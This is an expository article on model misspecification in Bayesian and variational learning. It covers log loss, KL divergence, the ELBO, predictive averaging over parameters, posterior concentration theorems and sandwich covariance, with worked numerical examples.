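# Model misspecification in Bayesian and variational learning, and averaging over parameters as a response

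## Models, posteriors and predictive distributions

A statistical model describes how data might arise, using a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple model has one or two parameters, a large neural network has billions, and learning means using data to find good values for them. Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over all possible parameter values instead of choosing a single one. It then averages the predictions made with each value, giving more weight to the values that the data support. Variational learning approximates this with less computation and is common where the exact calculation would take too long.

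All of this works best when some setting of the parameters reproduces the process behind the data. Usually none does, for example because measurements scatter more widely than the formula allows or a straight line stands in for a curved relationship. Statisticians then call the model misspecified. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data generally do not fix this, whereas a badly chosen starting assumption about the parameters loses its influence as data accumulate. One remedy is a better model. Another, developed in *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) and *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025), is to keep the imperfect model and change the weights in the average so that the averaged prediction comes as close to the truth as possible.

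### Model classes, log loss and KL divergence

A parametric model class is the set of distributions P_θ obtained by varying the parameter θ in a formula. Each P_θ has a density p_θ, and p_θ(x) measures how probable the observation x is under P_θ. The data x_1, …, x_n come independently from an unknown distribution P0, the data-generating distribution. P0 can describe a real random process or, as Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) read it in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, the beliefs about the data that an analyst would hold after unlimited time to reflect. The mathematics is the same on either reading.

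As a simple example, an instrument produces readings with an unknown centre θ, and the analyst assumes that they are normally distributed around it with variance 1. The model class then consists of the distributions N(θ, 1), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. In fact the readings come from N(0, 4). Their standard deviation is 2, whereas every distribution in the class has standard deviation 1, whatever the value of θ.

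To compare predictions one needs a score. The log loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm (natural logarithm, here) of the probability or density that it gave to what happened. For the member N(θ, 1) and a reading x, it equals 0.919 + (x − θ)²/2, where 0.919 is half the logarithm of 2π. With θ = 0, a reading of 0 costs 0.919 and a reading of 4 costs 8.919. The true distribution N(0, 4) pays 1.612 and 3.612 for the same two readings. So the narrow distribution does better in the middle and far worse at the edges, and readings beyond ±4 are not freakish: under N(0, 4) they turn up about once in 22 draws, where N(0, 1) puts the odds near one in 16,000. (Log loss can be negative when the outcome is continuous, because a density can exceed 1. Only differences in log loss matter.)

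Jewson and colleagues repeat the classic argument for using the logarithm. A score should be proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating what they really believe, and local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Log loss is the only score with both properties. Jewson and colleagues also stress its drawback that a few observations in the tails can dominate the total, as the reading of 4 illustrates.

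Averaged over data from P0, the log loss of a prediction P cannot fall below the log loss of P0 itself. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951) is the excess:

KL(P0 ‖ P) = expected log loss of P − expected log loss of P0

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and it is zero only when P and P0 coincide. In the example, (x − θ)² averages 4 + θ² over the data, so the member N(θ, 1) has an expected log loss of 2.919 + θ²/2. The true distribution has an expected log loss of 2.112. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.807 + θ²/2.

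The expected log loss of P0 does not depend on the prediction, so KL divergence and expected log loss rank predictions in the same order. We cannot calculate the divergence because P0 is unknown, but we can estimate the expected log loss by averaging the log loss over the observed data.

### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive distribution

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution Π over the parameter with density π, which encodes what the analyst thinks plausible before seeing data. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior Π_n, with density

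π_n(θ) = π(θ) × p_θ(x_1) × … × p_θ(x_n) / Z

Parameter settings that give the observed data high probability gain weight. The denominator Z, called the evidence, is the integral of the numerator over all θ, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to 1.

To predict a new observation, the analyst averages the densities in the model class over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution, with density ∫ p_θ(x) π_n(θ) dθ. When the class contains P0, this is in a well-defined sense the best prediction available, a result that McLatchie and colleagues trace to Aitchison (1975). This guarantee no longer holds when P0 is outside the class.

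For the instrument, let the prior be flat: π(θ) = 1 for every θ. This prior is improper, meaning that it integrates to infinity over the whole line and so is not a probability distribution. It can still be used here because the posterior integrates to 1, as Nosedal explains in *Bayesian Inference for Normal Mean*. The product of the n normal densities, viewed as a function of θ, is a bell curve centred on the sample mean x̄, so the posterior is N(x̄, 1/n).

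Under the model, a new reading is θ plus independent noise of variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the posterior predictive distribution is N(x̄, 1 + 1/n). With 25 readings its variance is 1.04, whereas the true variance is 4. Neither the posterior nor the predictive distribution depends on the observed spread of the readings, so two samples with the same size and mean give the same posterior even if their spreads differ.

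### The posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem

Bayes' rule looks like pure bookkeeping with probabilities, but it also solves a minimisation problem. Let Q be any probability distribution over θ, with density q, and write E_Q for an average over Q. The posterior is the Q that makes the following quantity smallest:

E_Q[ −(1/n) Σ_i log p_θ(x_i) ] + (1/n) KL(Q ‖ Π)

The first term is the average over Q of each member's loss on the data. The second penalizes moving away from the prior. The KL divergence here compares distributions over parameters, whereas earlier it compared distributions over data, but the definition is the same, the average under Q of log q(θ) − log π(θ).

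The proof is short. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, set it out in full and credit the result to Csiszár and to Donsker and Varadhan, both in 1975, with a rediscovery in statistics by Zellner in 1988. Multiply the objective by n and collect the logarithms:

E_Q[ log q(θ) − log π(θ) − Σ_i log p_θ(x_i) ]

By Bayes' rule, the prior density times the densities of the data equals Z times the posterior density. Substituting that in gives

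KL(Q ‖ Π_n) − log Z

Z does not depend on Q, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q is the posterior. The posterior is therefore the unique minimiser of the rescaled objective, and the minimum value is −log Z.

The objective above depends only on the data, the model and the prior, so one can write it down without already having the posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues use this to answer the objection that the result could seem trivial, since any divergence from Q to the posterior is smallest when Q is the posterior, and infinitely many optimisation problems therefore have the same answer. They accept this but reply that those problems are circular, because one needs the posterior to state them. The objective above shows what a person who uses Bayes' rule is minimising, whether or not the model is right, so one can ask whether it is the right thing to minimise.

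Without the KL penalty, the best Q would put all its weight on the single value of θ that fits the data best. With a continuous prior, the penalty rules this out because a distribution concentrated on one point has infinite KL divergence from the prior. Jewson justifies using KL divergence, rather than any other divergence, by coherence, which means that updating on half the data and then on the other half gives the same posterior as updating on all of it at once.

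The instrument shows the two terms pulling against each other. Try Q = N(m, s²). The average member loss on the data is

0.919 + (1/2n) Σ_i (x_i − m)² + s²/2

and with a flat prior the penalty reduces, up to a constant, to −(1/2n) log s². The best m is the sample mean. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = 1/n, so the minimiser is N(x̄, 1/n), the posterior that Bayes' rule gave directly. Notice where the width comes from. Spreading Q out always raises the average member loss, by s²/2, because most members then sit further from the centre of the data. Only the penalty favours any width, and its weight shrinks as 1/n.

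### Variational inference and the ELBO

For the instrument, everything has a closed form, but for most models of interest Z does not. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give the example of data that come in K clusters with unknown centres. Computing the evidence means summing over all K^n possible assignments of n observations to clusters. With 3 clusters and 100 observations, the sum has more than 10^47 terms.

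Variational inference avoids the sum by restricting the search. The analyst picks a manageable family of distributions over θ, for instance those that treat every parameter as independent of the others, and looks for the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. This seems to require the posterior, which is exactly what is missing. But the identity from the proof above rearranges to

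log Z − KL(Q ‖ Π_n) = E_Q[ Σ_i log p_θ(x_i) ] − KL(Q ‖ Π)

and the right-hand side involves neither Z nor the posterior. It is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Because the divergence on the left is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log Z, whence the name, and raising it must lower the divergence from Q to the posterior by the same amount.

The ELBO is the objective that defines the posterior, multiplied by −n. So variational inference solves the same problem as Bayes' rule, but over a smaller set of candidates. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that it gives the best answer within a given family by the standard of Bayes' rule. If the family contains the posterior, as the normal distributions do for the instrument, the answer is exact.

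In practice other approximations often work better. Knoblauch and colleagues suggest that the family may be too limited to come close to the posterior, or the objective may not match what the analyst wanted. The distinction matters under misspecification. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally makes the posterior too narrow. A richer family can correct this by bringing Q closer to the Bayesian posterior, but that need not bring the predictions closer to P0.

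### Averaging predictions with any mixing distribution

Nothing about averaging predictions requires the weights to come from Bayes' rule. Javeed, Kouri and colleagues (2026), in *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference*, use the term mixing distribution for any probability distribution Q over the parameter. Its ensemble predictive distribution, P_Q, has the density

p_Q(x) = ∫ p_θ(x) dQ(θ)

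The posterior is one choice of Q, and a variational approximation is another. Q may also put equal weight on each of five trained neural networks, or all its weight on a single θ, in which case P_Q is P_θ.

P_Q averages predictions, not parameters. If Q puts half its weight on θ = −1 and half on θ = 1 in the instrument model, the average parameter is 0, but P_Q is an even mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) rather than N(0, 1). This mixture has variance 2 and lies outside the model class, so averaging can produce distributions that no single θ can. For a Gaussian Q = N(m, s²), P_Q = N(m, 1 + s²), by the same addition of variances as before.

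There are now two ways to score Q on an observation x, and Javeed and colleagues locate the difference in the order of two operations. One can take the log loss of each member and then average, which gives the average member loss, or average the densities first and then take the log loss of the result, −log p_Q(x), which is the ensemble loss. Jensen's inequality for the logarithm orders them:

−log p_Q(x) ≤ E_Q[ −log p_θ(x) ]

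The function −log is convex, so a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. The average member loss is a height on such a line, and the ensemble loss is the height of the curve directly below it.

Suppose two weather models give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it rains. Their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. Averaging the two forecasts gives rain a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.693. The Jensen gap is the difference between 1.204 and 0.693, which is 0.511. It is zero when all models with nonzero weight give the outcome the same probability, and it grows as they disagree. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the averaged forecast's loss is no higher than the models' average loss, but the averaged forecast can still do much worse than the best model, as it does here (0.693 against 0.105).

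Since the inequality holds for every x, it also holds on average over the observed data or over P0. Masegosa states it for the average over P0, where the average member loss is an upper bound on the expected loss of the averaged prediction. The Bayesian posterior and the ELBO both use this upper bound, but the loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution, P_Q with Q equal to the posterior, is the ensemble loss.

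## What it means for a model class to be misspecified

If some member of the class equals P0, putting all of Q's weight on that member minimizes both the average member loss and the ensemble loss. The two losses can therefore require different choices of Q only when the class does not contain P0.

A model class is well specified if P_θ = P0 for some θ, and misspecified otherwise. The whole distribution must match, so the wrong variance alone makes the instrument's class misspecified. If the analyst also lets the variance vary, using all distributions N(θ, v), the class contains N(0, 4) and is well specified. Misspecification depends only on the class and P0, not on the prior.

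In regression and classification, the model describes an outcome x given an input z, but not how the inputs arise. Its members are conditional distributions P_θ(x | z). Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, define the KL divergence for such a model as its average over the true distribution of inputs. The class is well specified if a single θ gives the true conditional distribution at essentially every input that occurs. A straight-line regression with constant noise is therefore misspecified if the true relationship is curved, or if the relationship is linear but the noise is larger for some inputs than for others. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* makes the same distinction for classifiers modelled with a constant error rate, where the set may lack the best classifier, or may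 contain it while the true error rate varies with the input.

Economists often want a model to do more than match the distribution of the data. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, consider a researcher who wants the average effect of a treatment and uses a variable that randomly nudges people into it. The researcher's model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. With one such variable, the model's equation has an exact solution even if that assumption is false, but the solution may then be the average effect among only the people who respond to the nudge. This mismatch between the solution and the effect the researcher wants is econometric misspecification. Statistical misspecification concerns only the distribution of the data, and it is the sense that matters for prediction.

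### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Analysts who know that a class is misspecified can still differ in how much they know about the truth. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines three situations for a list of candidate models, using names from Bernardo and Smith (1994). A problem is M-closed if one of the candidates is the true model, though nobody knows which. It is M-complete if the true model exists outside the list, but the analyst sticks to the list because the true model is too slow to compute or too hard to explain. It is M-open if the truth is outside the list and the analyst cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

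An engineer who replaces a week-long simulation with a quick regression formula has an M-complete problem. Measurements of the universe's expansion rate contradict the standard cosmological model's prediction, and cosmologists have no agreed replacement for the model. This problem, which McLatchie and colleagues use to motivate their work, is M-open. Real M-closed problems are rare. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls both M-closed and M-complete simplifications of reality, since outside computer simulations there is little reason to think that any model reflects the truth.

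Papers draw the border between M-complete and M-open differently. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes the disagreement and bases the distinction on whether one can conceptualise the data-generating mechanism at all, whereas *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) bases it on whether the analyst has formulated a model that they believe. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) has a variant called M-completed, in which the analyst gives up on a true model but still builds a reference model to judge the others by. Jewson uses M-open for any Bayesian updating with a model known to be misspecified.

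If we treat each θ as a candidate, M-closed means well specified, and M-complete and M-open are both forms of misspecification. In an M-complete problem, the analyst can calculate the expected loss of any prediction under the believed model. In an M-open problem, the analyst has to estimate that loss from the data, for instance by fitting the model without one observation and scoring the prediction for it, as Yao and colleagues do. According to *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, treating an M-complete problem as M-closed often gives a biased predictor based on a wrong model. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* assumes an M-complete problem because proofs about P0 need a P0 to refer to.

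### Other reasons why predictions fail

Many bad predictions have causes other than the model class, such as too little data. In the instrument example, if the analyst predicts with the single member centred at the sample mean, the KL divergence from P0 averages 0.807 + 2/n over repeated samples. The 0.807 comes from the wrong variance and stays the same as n grows, while the 2/n comes from limited data and falls from 0.08 with 25 readings to 0.002 with 1,000. Misspecification can also slow learning. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a class of two coins, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, the posterior settles on 0.8, the better of the two, but it needs considerably more flips than it would if the true probability were 0.8.

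A bad prior also usually loses its influence as data accumulate. Suppose the readings come from N(0, 1) and the analyst starts from the prior N(10, 1). The posterior mean is then 10/(n + 1) on average, so it is off by 1 after 9 readings and by 0.1 after 99. The exception is a prior that gives zero weight to some region of θ. The posterior then also gives that region zero weight, however much data there is, so the analyst has in effect chosen a smaller class. That class is misspecified if P0 corresponds to a θ in the excluded region.

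Inexact inference affects Q but not the model class, so a richer variational family or more computation can fix it. Neither helps with the instrument, whose posterior is already exact. Q = N(0, 3) is very different from that posterior but predicts much better, because its averaged prediction is N(0, 1 + 3), which is P0 itself.

Outliers are harder to classify. Suppose someone typing an instrument's readings into a file drops a decimal point, so that 4.0 becomes 40. Under N(0, 1) this entry has a log loss of about 801. One analyst will blame the data. Another, who does not know about the error, may suspect a rare instrument failure that the model leaves out. Jewson deliberately stays neutral on whether the model or the data "causes" misspecification, and points out that an outlier can come from either. This seems right for a definition, because P0 is the process that produces the recorded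 data, including typing errors.

How to respond to misspecification depends on what one wants to predict. Hardly anyone wants to predict the next typing error, but an engineer might well want to predict the next failure. The choice of score reflects that judgement, because the 40 can strongly affect log loss but has little effect on a score with an upper limit. McLatchie and colleagues consider data in which a small fraction comes from an unrelated source. They expect, but have not proved, that optimising the averaged prediction with an outlier-resistant score would roughly recover the mixing distribution behind the clean data, and that log loss would behave completely differently. Misspecification can also occur without outliers. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main example, the trouble comes from points that lie exactly on the true line, where the model assumes noise.

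A shift between training and test data is a separate issue from misspecification, because it involves two data-generating distributions. If only the distribution of inputs changes, a well-specified conditional model keeps the same best θ, provided the training inputs determine it, whereas the best θ for a misspecified model generally changes. For example, suppose the true mean outcome is z² and the model is a straight line with normal noise of constant variance. The best line is z − 1/6 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 2z − 2/3 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. At z = 2, where the true mean is 4, these lines predict 1.83 and 3.33. Andrews and colleagues describe a similar choice in logistic regression, where one option is to weight each input value by how common it is, which favours a good fit at common values. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes,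 even a well-specified model fails.

An analyst can only partly determine which of these problems they have. Tests can reveal that a model is misspecified, but *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) stresses that one can never be sure that it is well specified. Andrews and colleagues similarly argue that the data put a lower bound on the degree of misspecification but no upper bound.

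### Trivial misspecification, non-trivial misspecification and convex recovery

The Q that reproduced P0 for the instrument raises the question of when such a Q exists. McLatchie and colleagues sort misspecified classes by what averaging can achieve, measured by the expected score under P0 (the expected log loss, if that is the score):

- Misspecification is trivial if some single member does at least as well as every average of members.
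- It is non-trivial if some average does strictly better than all single members.
- The class allows convex recovery if some average equals P0 exactly.

Convex recovery is ordinarily a special case of non-trivial misspecification, since nothing can beat P0 under a proper score. (A class without a best member can fall between the first two definitions. If a coin always lands heads and the class allows every bias strictly between 0 and 1, no member is best, yet no average beats them all.)

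All three can occur with the class N(θ, 1), depending on where the data come from. The table gives expected log losses. In each row, the best single member is N(0, 1).

| P0 | Best single member | An average of members | P0 itself | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1/4) | 1.044 | none better | 0.726 | trivial |
| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 2.419 | 1.968, with Q = N(0, 2) | 1.792 | non-trivial |
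| N(0, 4) | 2.919 | 2.112, with Q = N(0, 3) | 2.112 | convex recovery |

Averaging over θ can only add spread. In the first row, every member is already too wide, so averaging worsens the fit. In the second row, the extra spread improves the fit a good deal, but no average matches P0, because any average of normal distributions gives some probability to readings beyond ±3, which never occur.

The first two definitions are relative to a scoring rule because the choice of rule can affect whether averaging helps, although it does not affect whether an average equals P0. The same class, with the same data, can be trivially misspecified under one scoring rule and non-trivially misspecified under another.

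Grünwald and van Ommen had earlier distinguished "benign" from "bad" misspecification for log loss. In their sense, misspecification is benign if adding all averages of members to the class brings it no closer to P0 in KL divergence, which amounts to trivial misspecification under log loss. It is bad if, with non-negligible probability, the Bayesian predictive distribution differs substantially from every member of the class over a range of sample sizes. Bad misspecification cannot occur if the class is convex, meaning it already contains every average of its members.

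Non-trivial misspecification means that a better average exists, while bad misspecification concerns what the Bayesian posterior does with finite data, although McLatchie and colleagues present the first as a generalisation of the second. The instrument is non-trivially misspecified, but its predictive distribution N(x̄, 1 + 1/n) stays close to the member N(x̄, 1) at every sample size beyond the first few. The posterior therefore misses the better average, but the misspecification is not bad in Grünwald and van Ommen's sense. In their regression experiment, the posterior does spread over many members, and the mixture has a good log loss but a poor squared error.

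### Three misspecified regressions

McLatchie and colleagues illustrate the categories with a two-input linear regression, x = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + noise, that assumes normal noise with fixed variance. They misspecify the model in three ways and generate 500 training observations for each.

In the first regression, the noise comes from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. The coefficients keep their meaning, and McLatchie and colleagues call this case trivial. They score predictions here with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a prediction with an observation through a similarity function. The function they use limits the penalty from any one observation.

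Under log loss, a class of lines with Gaussian noise is misspecified when the real noise follows a t-distribution whose density falls off as the fourth power of distance, because an average over lines can then predict better than any single line. One such average gives weight 1/D⁴ to a line at a large distance D from the best one, measured in standard deviations of the model's noise, and the remaining weight to the best line. This raises the log loss on ordinary observations by about 1/D⁴. But a share of the observations proportional to 1/D⁴ falls close to the distant line, and their log loss drops from about D²/2 to about 4 log D. When D is large enough, the reduction outweighs the increase.

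In another version the noise is normal again, but θ₂ is 2 or −2 for each observation, with equal probability. The best single line under log loss has θ₂ = 0, the average of the two values. This line gives the second input no effect, although that input affects every outcome. If the model's noise variance is the true one, a Q with half its weight on 2 and half on −2 reproduces the data-generating process, so this is convex recovery. In their experiment, McLatchie and colleagues fix the model's noise variance at the residual variance of a least-squares fit. That value is too large because it counts the sign flips as noise, so the recovery can only be approximate.

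The remaining case combines t-distributed noise with the flipping sign. Two lines capture the flips. But at any given input, averaging over coefficients gives normal noise plus an independent shift, and a t-distribution does not have that form. The misspecification is non-trivial, and no average matches the true distribution exactly, though one can come close.

McLatchie and colleagues compared two posteriors on these data, both built on the squared MMD. One averages the members' scores, as Bayes' rule does with log loss. The other, their predictively oriented (PrO) posterior, scores the members' averaged prediction. The PrO posterior did better on 1,000 test observations and was the only one to represent the distortions in the two cases with a flipping coefficient.

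### One flip per coin, or two

All of these cases depend on an unstated choice of what counts as one observation. Suppose a large bag contains identical-looking coins, half of which land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. The model gives all coins the same heads probability θ, which is false.

Now suppose we draw coins from the bag and flip each one once. Heads comes up with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is exactly what the member θ = 0.5 predicts. By the definition, the class is well specified, even though no coin in the bag has a heads probability of 0.5. Someone who only ever sees one flip per coin can't make better predictions than the model's. They also can't discover that there are two kinds of coin, because a Q split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same predictions as a Q that puts everything on 0.5.

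Flip each coin twice and things change. The observation is now a pair:

| Pair | True probability | Best single member (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| heads, tails | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| tails, heads | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| tails, tails | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The first entry, for instance, is the average of 0.2² and 0.8². The KL divergence between the two columns of probabilities is 0.68 × log(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 × log(0.16/0.25), or about 0.066 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). All of it comes from the second flip. After a head, the coin is more likely to be one of the 0.8 kind, so the true probability of another head is 0.68, but the model still assigns 0.5. The divergence per flip grows with the number of flips per coin, approaching about 0.19 nats.

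So the class is misspecified for pairs, but it allows convex recovery, because the evenly split Q reproduces the true probabilities of all four pairs. This works only if one averages the probabilities of whole pairs. Averaging the prediction for each flip separately and then multiplying gives each flip 0.5 and each pair 0.25, which removes the gain. In Grünwald and van Ommen's terms, the class of all biased coins is convex for single flips, because an average of two such coins behaves like a third, but it is not convex for pairs. The same model of the same bag is therefore correct for predicting a single flip and misspecified for predicting a coin's record, so an analyst has to decide which to predict before asking whether averaging could help.

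## What Bayesian and variational posteriors converge to when the model is wrong

### The guarantee when the model is right

Aitchison's 1975 result, that the posterior predictive distribution is the best prediction when the model is right, assumes that θ is drawn from the analyst's own prior and that n + 1 observations are then drawn from P_θ. The analyst sees the first n and predicts the last, using any rule that turns data into a distribution. Under these assumptions, the last observation follows the posterior predictive distribution exactly, given the first n. Log loss is proper, so no other prediction has a lower expected loss, and the expected loss of a prediction R is higher by KL(posterior predictive ‖ R).

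This result holds on average over the prior, not for each θ. If θ is 0, for example, nothing beats always predicting N(0, 1). Still, the posterior predictive distribution often does better at every θ than the plug-in prediction, which uses the single member that fits the data best. Kuboki points out that the plug-in prediction treats the estimate as exact and so can seriously understate how much new observations will vary. If the instrument's readings really came from N(θ, 1), then after n readings the plug-in prediction would have an average KL divergence of 1/(2n) from the truth, and the posterior predictive distribution would have ½ log(1 + 1/n), which is always smaller. These figures are 0.500 and 0.347 after one reading, and they agree to four decimal places after 100.

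The argument fails when P0 lies outside the model class, because the next observation then comes from P0 rather than from the posterior predictive distribution.

### Why the posterior collapses onto one member

Write L_n(θ) for the average log loss of the member θ on the data. The posterior is the Q that minimises

E_Q[ L_n(θ) ] + (1/n) KL(Q ‖ Π)

As n grows, L_n(θ) converges by the law of large numbers to L(θ), the expected log loss under P0, and the penalty vanishes because it is multiplied by 1/n. This leaves E_Q[L(θ)], the average of the members' expected losses weighted by Q. An average is never below its smallest term, so the best Q puts all its weight on θ*, the member with the smallest expected loss. In this limit, Q gains no advantage from including members whose errors cancel out.

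The penalty delays the collapse but does not prevent it. With d parameters, the prior mass of a small ball of radius r around θ* shrinks like r^d, so if Q spreads its weight over that ball, KL(Q ‖ Π) grows like d log(1/r). If r = 1/√n, the penalty is roughly d log(n)/(2n), and the loss inside the ball exceeds the minimum only by something of order 1/n. So some Q brings the objective within about d log(n)/(2n) of the minimum loss. If Q instead keeps a share w of its weight on members whose expected loss is at least δ above the minimum, the objective is at least wδ above the minimum loss. Such a Q can be optimal only if w is below about d log(n)/(2nδ), which goes to zero as n grows.

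Bayes' rule shows that the real decline is faster still. The posterior density at θ, relative to that at θ*, is the ratio of their prior densities times

exp( −n [ L_n(θ) − L_n(θ*) ] )

For the instrument, whose best member is θ* = 0, the member θ = 1 has an expected loss 0.5 above the minimum, so the exponent averages −50 after 100 readings. Every member of this class has a KL divergence of at least 0.807 nats from P0, but this shared amount cancels because the exponent depends only on the difference between the two members' losses. The posterior therefore narrows at the same speed whether the best member matches P0 exactly or fits it poorly.

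### Berk's theorem and what happens in a tie

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution P0. He called this set the asymptotic carrier, and it may contain more than one point. As stated in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the posterior probability of any open set containing all the minimisers tends to 1 for almost every sequence of data. The minimum is taken only over parameters that the prior does not rule out. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single point and found that exponential models, a family that includes the normal and Poisson distributions, behave well under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006),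 in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the concentration result to models with infinitely many parameters.

A posterior can concentrate on a set of parameter values, the carrier, without converging to a distribution over that set. Berk gave an example of this, and *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) gives the same warning for any case with tied minimisers.

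Suppose the analyst believes the instrument's readings are centred at either −1 or 1, with equal prior weight on each, while the readings still come from N(0, 4). Both members have a KL divergence of 1.307 from P0. Each reading x adds 2x to the log posterior odds in favour of 1, so the log odds follow a random walk whose steps have standard deviation 4. After 100 readings, one member has more than 99% of the posterior weight in about nine samples out of ten, although neither is better. As more data arrive, the member with more weight keeps changing. An even split would predict better than either member, but the posterior is close to an even split for a shrinking fraction of the time.

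Ties can also involve a continuum of parameters, as in neural networks, where many weight settings produce the same distribution. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that the posterior then favours the minimisers with the most prior mass near them. In Jin's example, a worker explains a stalled career by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The data fit perfectly if q = 0, whatever c is, or if q and c both equal a certain positive value, where the two cancel out. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip of width about √ε along the line q = 0 and a patch of area about ε around the isolated point. For small ε the strip has far more prior mass, so the worker ends up blaming only her ability. All the tied parameters here imply the same distribution, so the choice among them doesn't affect predictions.

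Prior mass near the best member θ* is necessary but not sufficient for concentration, as *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples. Concentration can fail because the posterior weight of a region S of the class depends on the average likelihood of its members, which the chain rule of probability turns into a product of one-step predictions. Each prediction is a mixture of members of S, weighted by how well they predicted the earlier observations. This mixture can be closer to P0 than θ* is, even when every member of S is further away. As long as it is closer, S gains weight relative to θ*.

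If S is convex, no mixture of its members can do better than θ*, and Ramamoorthi and colleagues prove that the posterior weight of S then goes to zero. For other classes, this result needs further assumptions. In a smooth class with a few parameters, the effect eventually disappears because the weights inside S also concentrate. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations as a case where the posterior converges to the best mixture of members instead of the best member.

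### The shape of the posterior near its limit

For large samples one can say more than where the posterior goes. The classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that, in a smooth and correct model, the posterior comes to look like a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the parameter that fits the data best. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved the version for wrong models. For independent observations, their main conditions are these:

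- A single θ* inside the parameter space minimises the KL divergence from P0, and the divergence there is finite.
- Near θ*, the log density changes smoothly with θ, at a rate that extreme observations do not blow up, and the KL divergence rises like a quadratic function in every direction.
- The prior density is continuous and positive near θ*.
- Enough data can distinguish θ* from all the members beyond any fixed distance. This holds, for example, if the parameter space is closed and bounded and the densities vary continuously with θ in a suitable sense.

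The posterior is then approximately N(θ̂, A⁻¹/n), where the matrix A describes the curvature of the expected log loss at θ*. As n grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and this Gaussian give to the same set of parameters tends to zero.

Without these conditions, the posterior can fail to converge. Suppose the instrument's readings follow a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. Every member N(θ, 1) then has infinite expected log loss, so none is best. The posterior is still N(x̄, 1/n), but the mean of n Cauchy readings is as variable as a single reading, so the posterior keeps narrowing around a centre that does not converge.

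However, the conditions are stronger than necessary. Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom violates the requirement on extreme observations, but it has a mean, and the instrument's posterior still converges to it. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions for models in which the log-likelihood is concave in θ and the prior is log-concave.

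### Curvature, score variance and the sandwich

The posterior's spread and the estimate's reliability come from two different matrices. Let ℓ(θ, x) = −log p_θ(x) be the log loss of one observation. The curvature matrix A is the expected second derivative of ℓ at θ*. The score-variance matrix B is the covariance, also at θ*, of the first derivative of ℓ, which statisticians call the score (up to its sign). Both expectations are over P0. (Notation varies. Kleijn and van der Vaart write V for the curvature, whereas Bochkina writes D for the curvature and V for the score variance.)

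Near the estimate, the total log loss on the data is approximately a quadratic with curvature nA. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a normal density, so the posterior is approximately normal with covariance A⁻¹/n, which does not depend on B.

To find how much θ̂ would vary from one sample to another, expand the first derivative of L_n around θ*. It is zero at θ̂, which gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −A⁻¹ × (first derivative of L_n at θ*)

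The derivative on the right is an average of n independent terms with mean zero and covariance B, so it has covariance B/n. Multiplying by A⁻¹ on both sides gives θ̂ the covariance

A⁻¹ B A⁻¹ / n

This is called the sandwich covariance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹ in A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits it to Huber in 1967 and White in 1982. When the model is correct, A and B are equal, which follows from differentiating the identity ∫ p_θ(x) dx = 1 twice, and the sandwich reduces to A⁻¹/n. Bayesian credible intervals that contain 95% of the posterior also contain the true parameter in 95% of samples only because A and B are equal.

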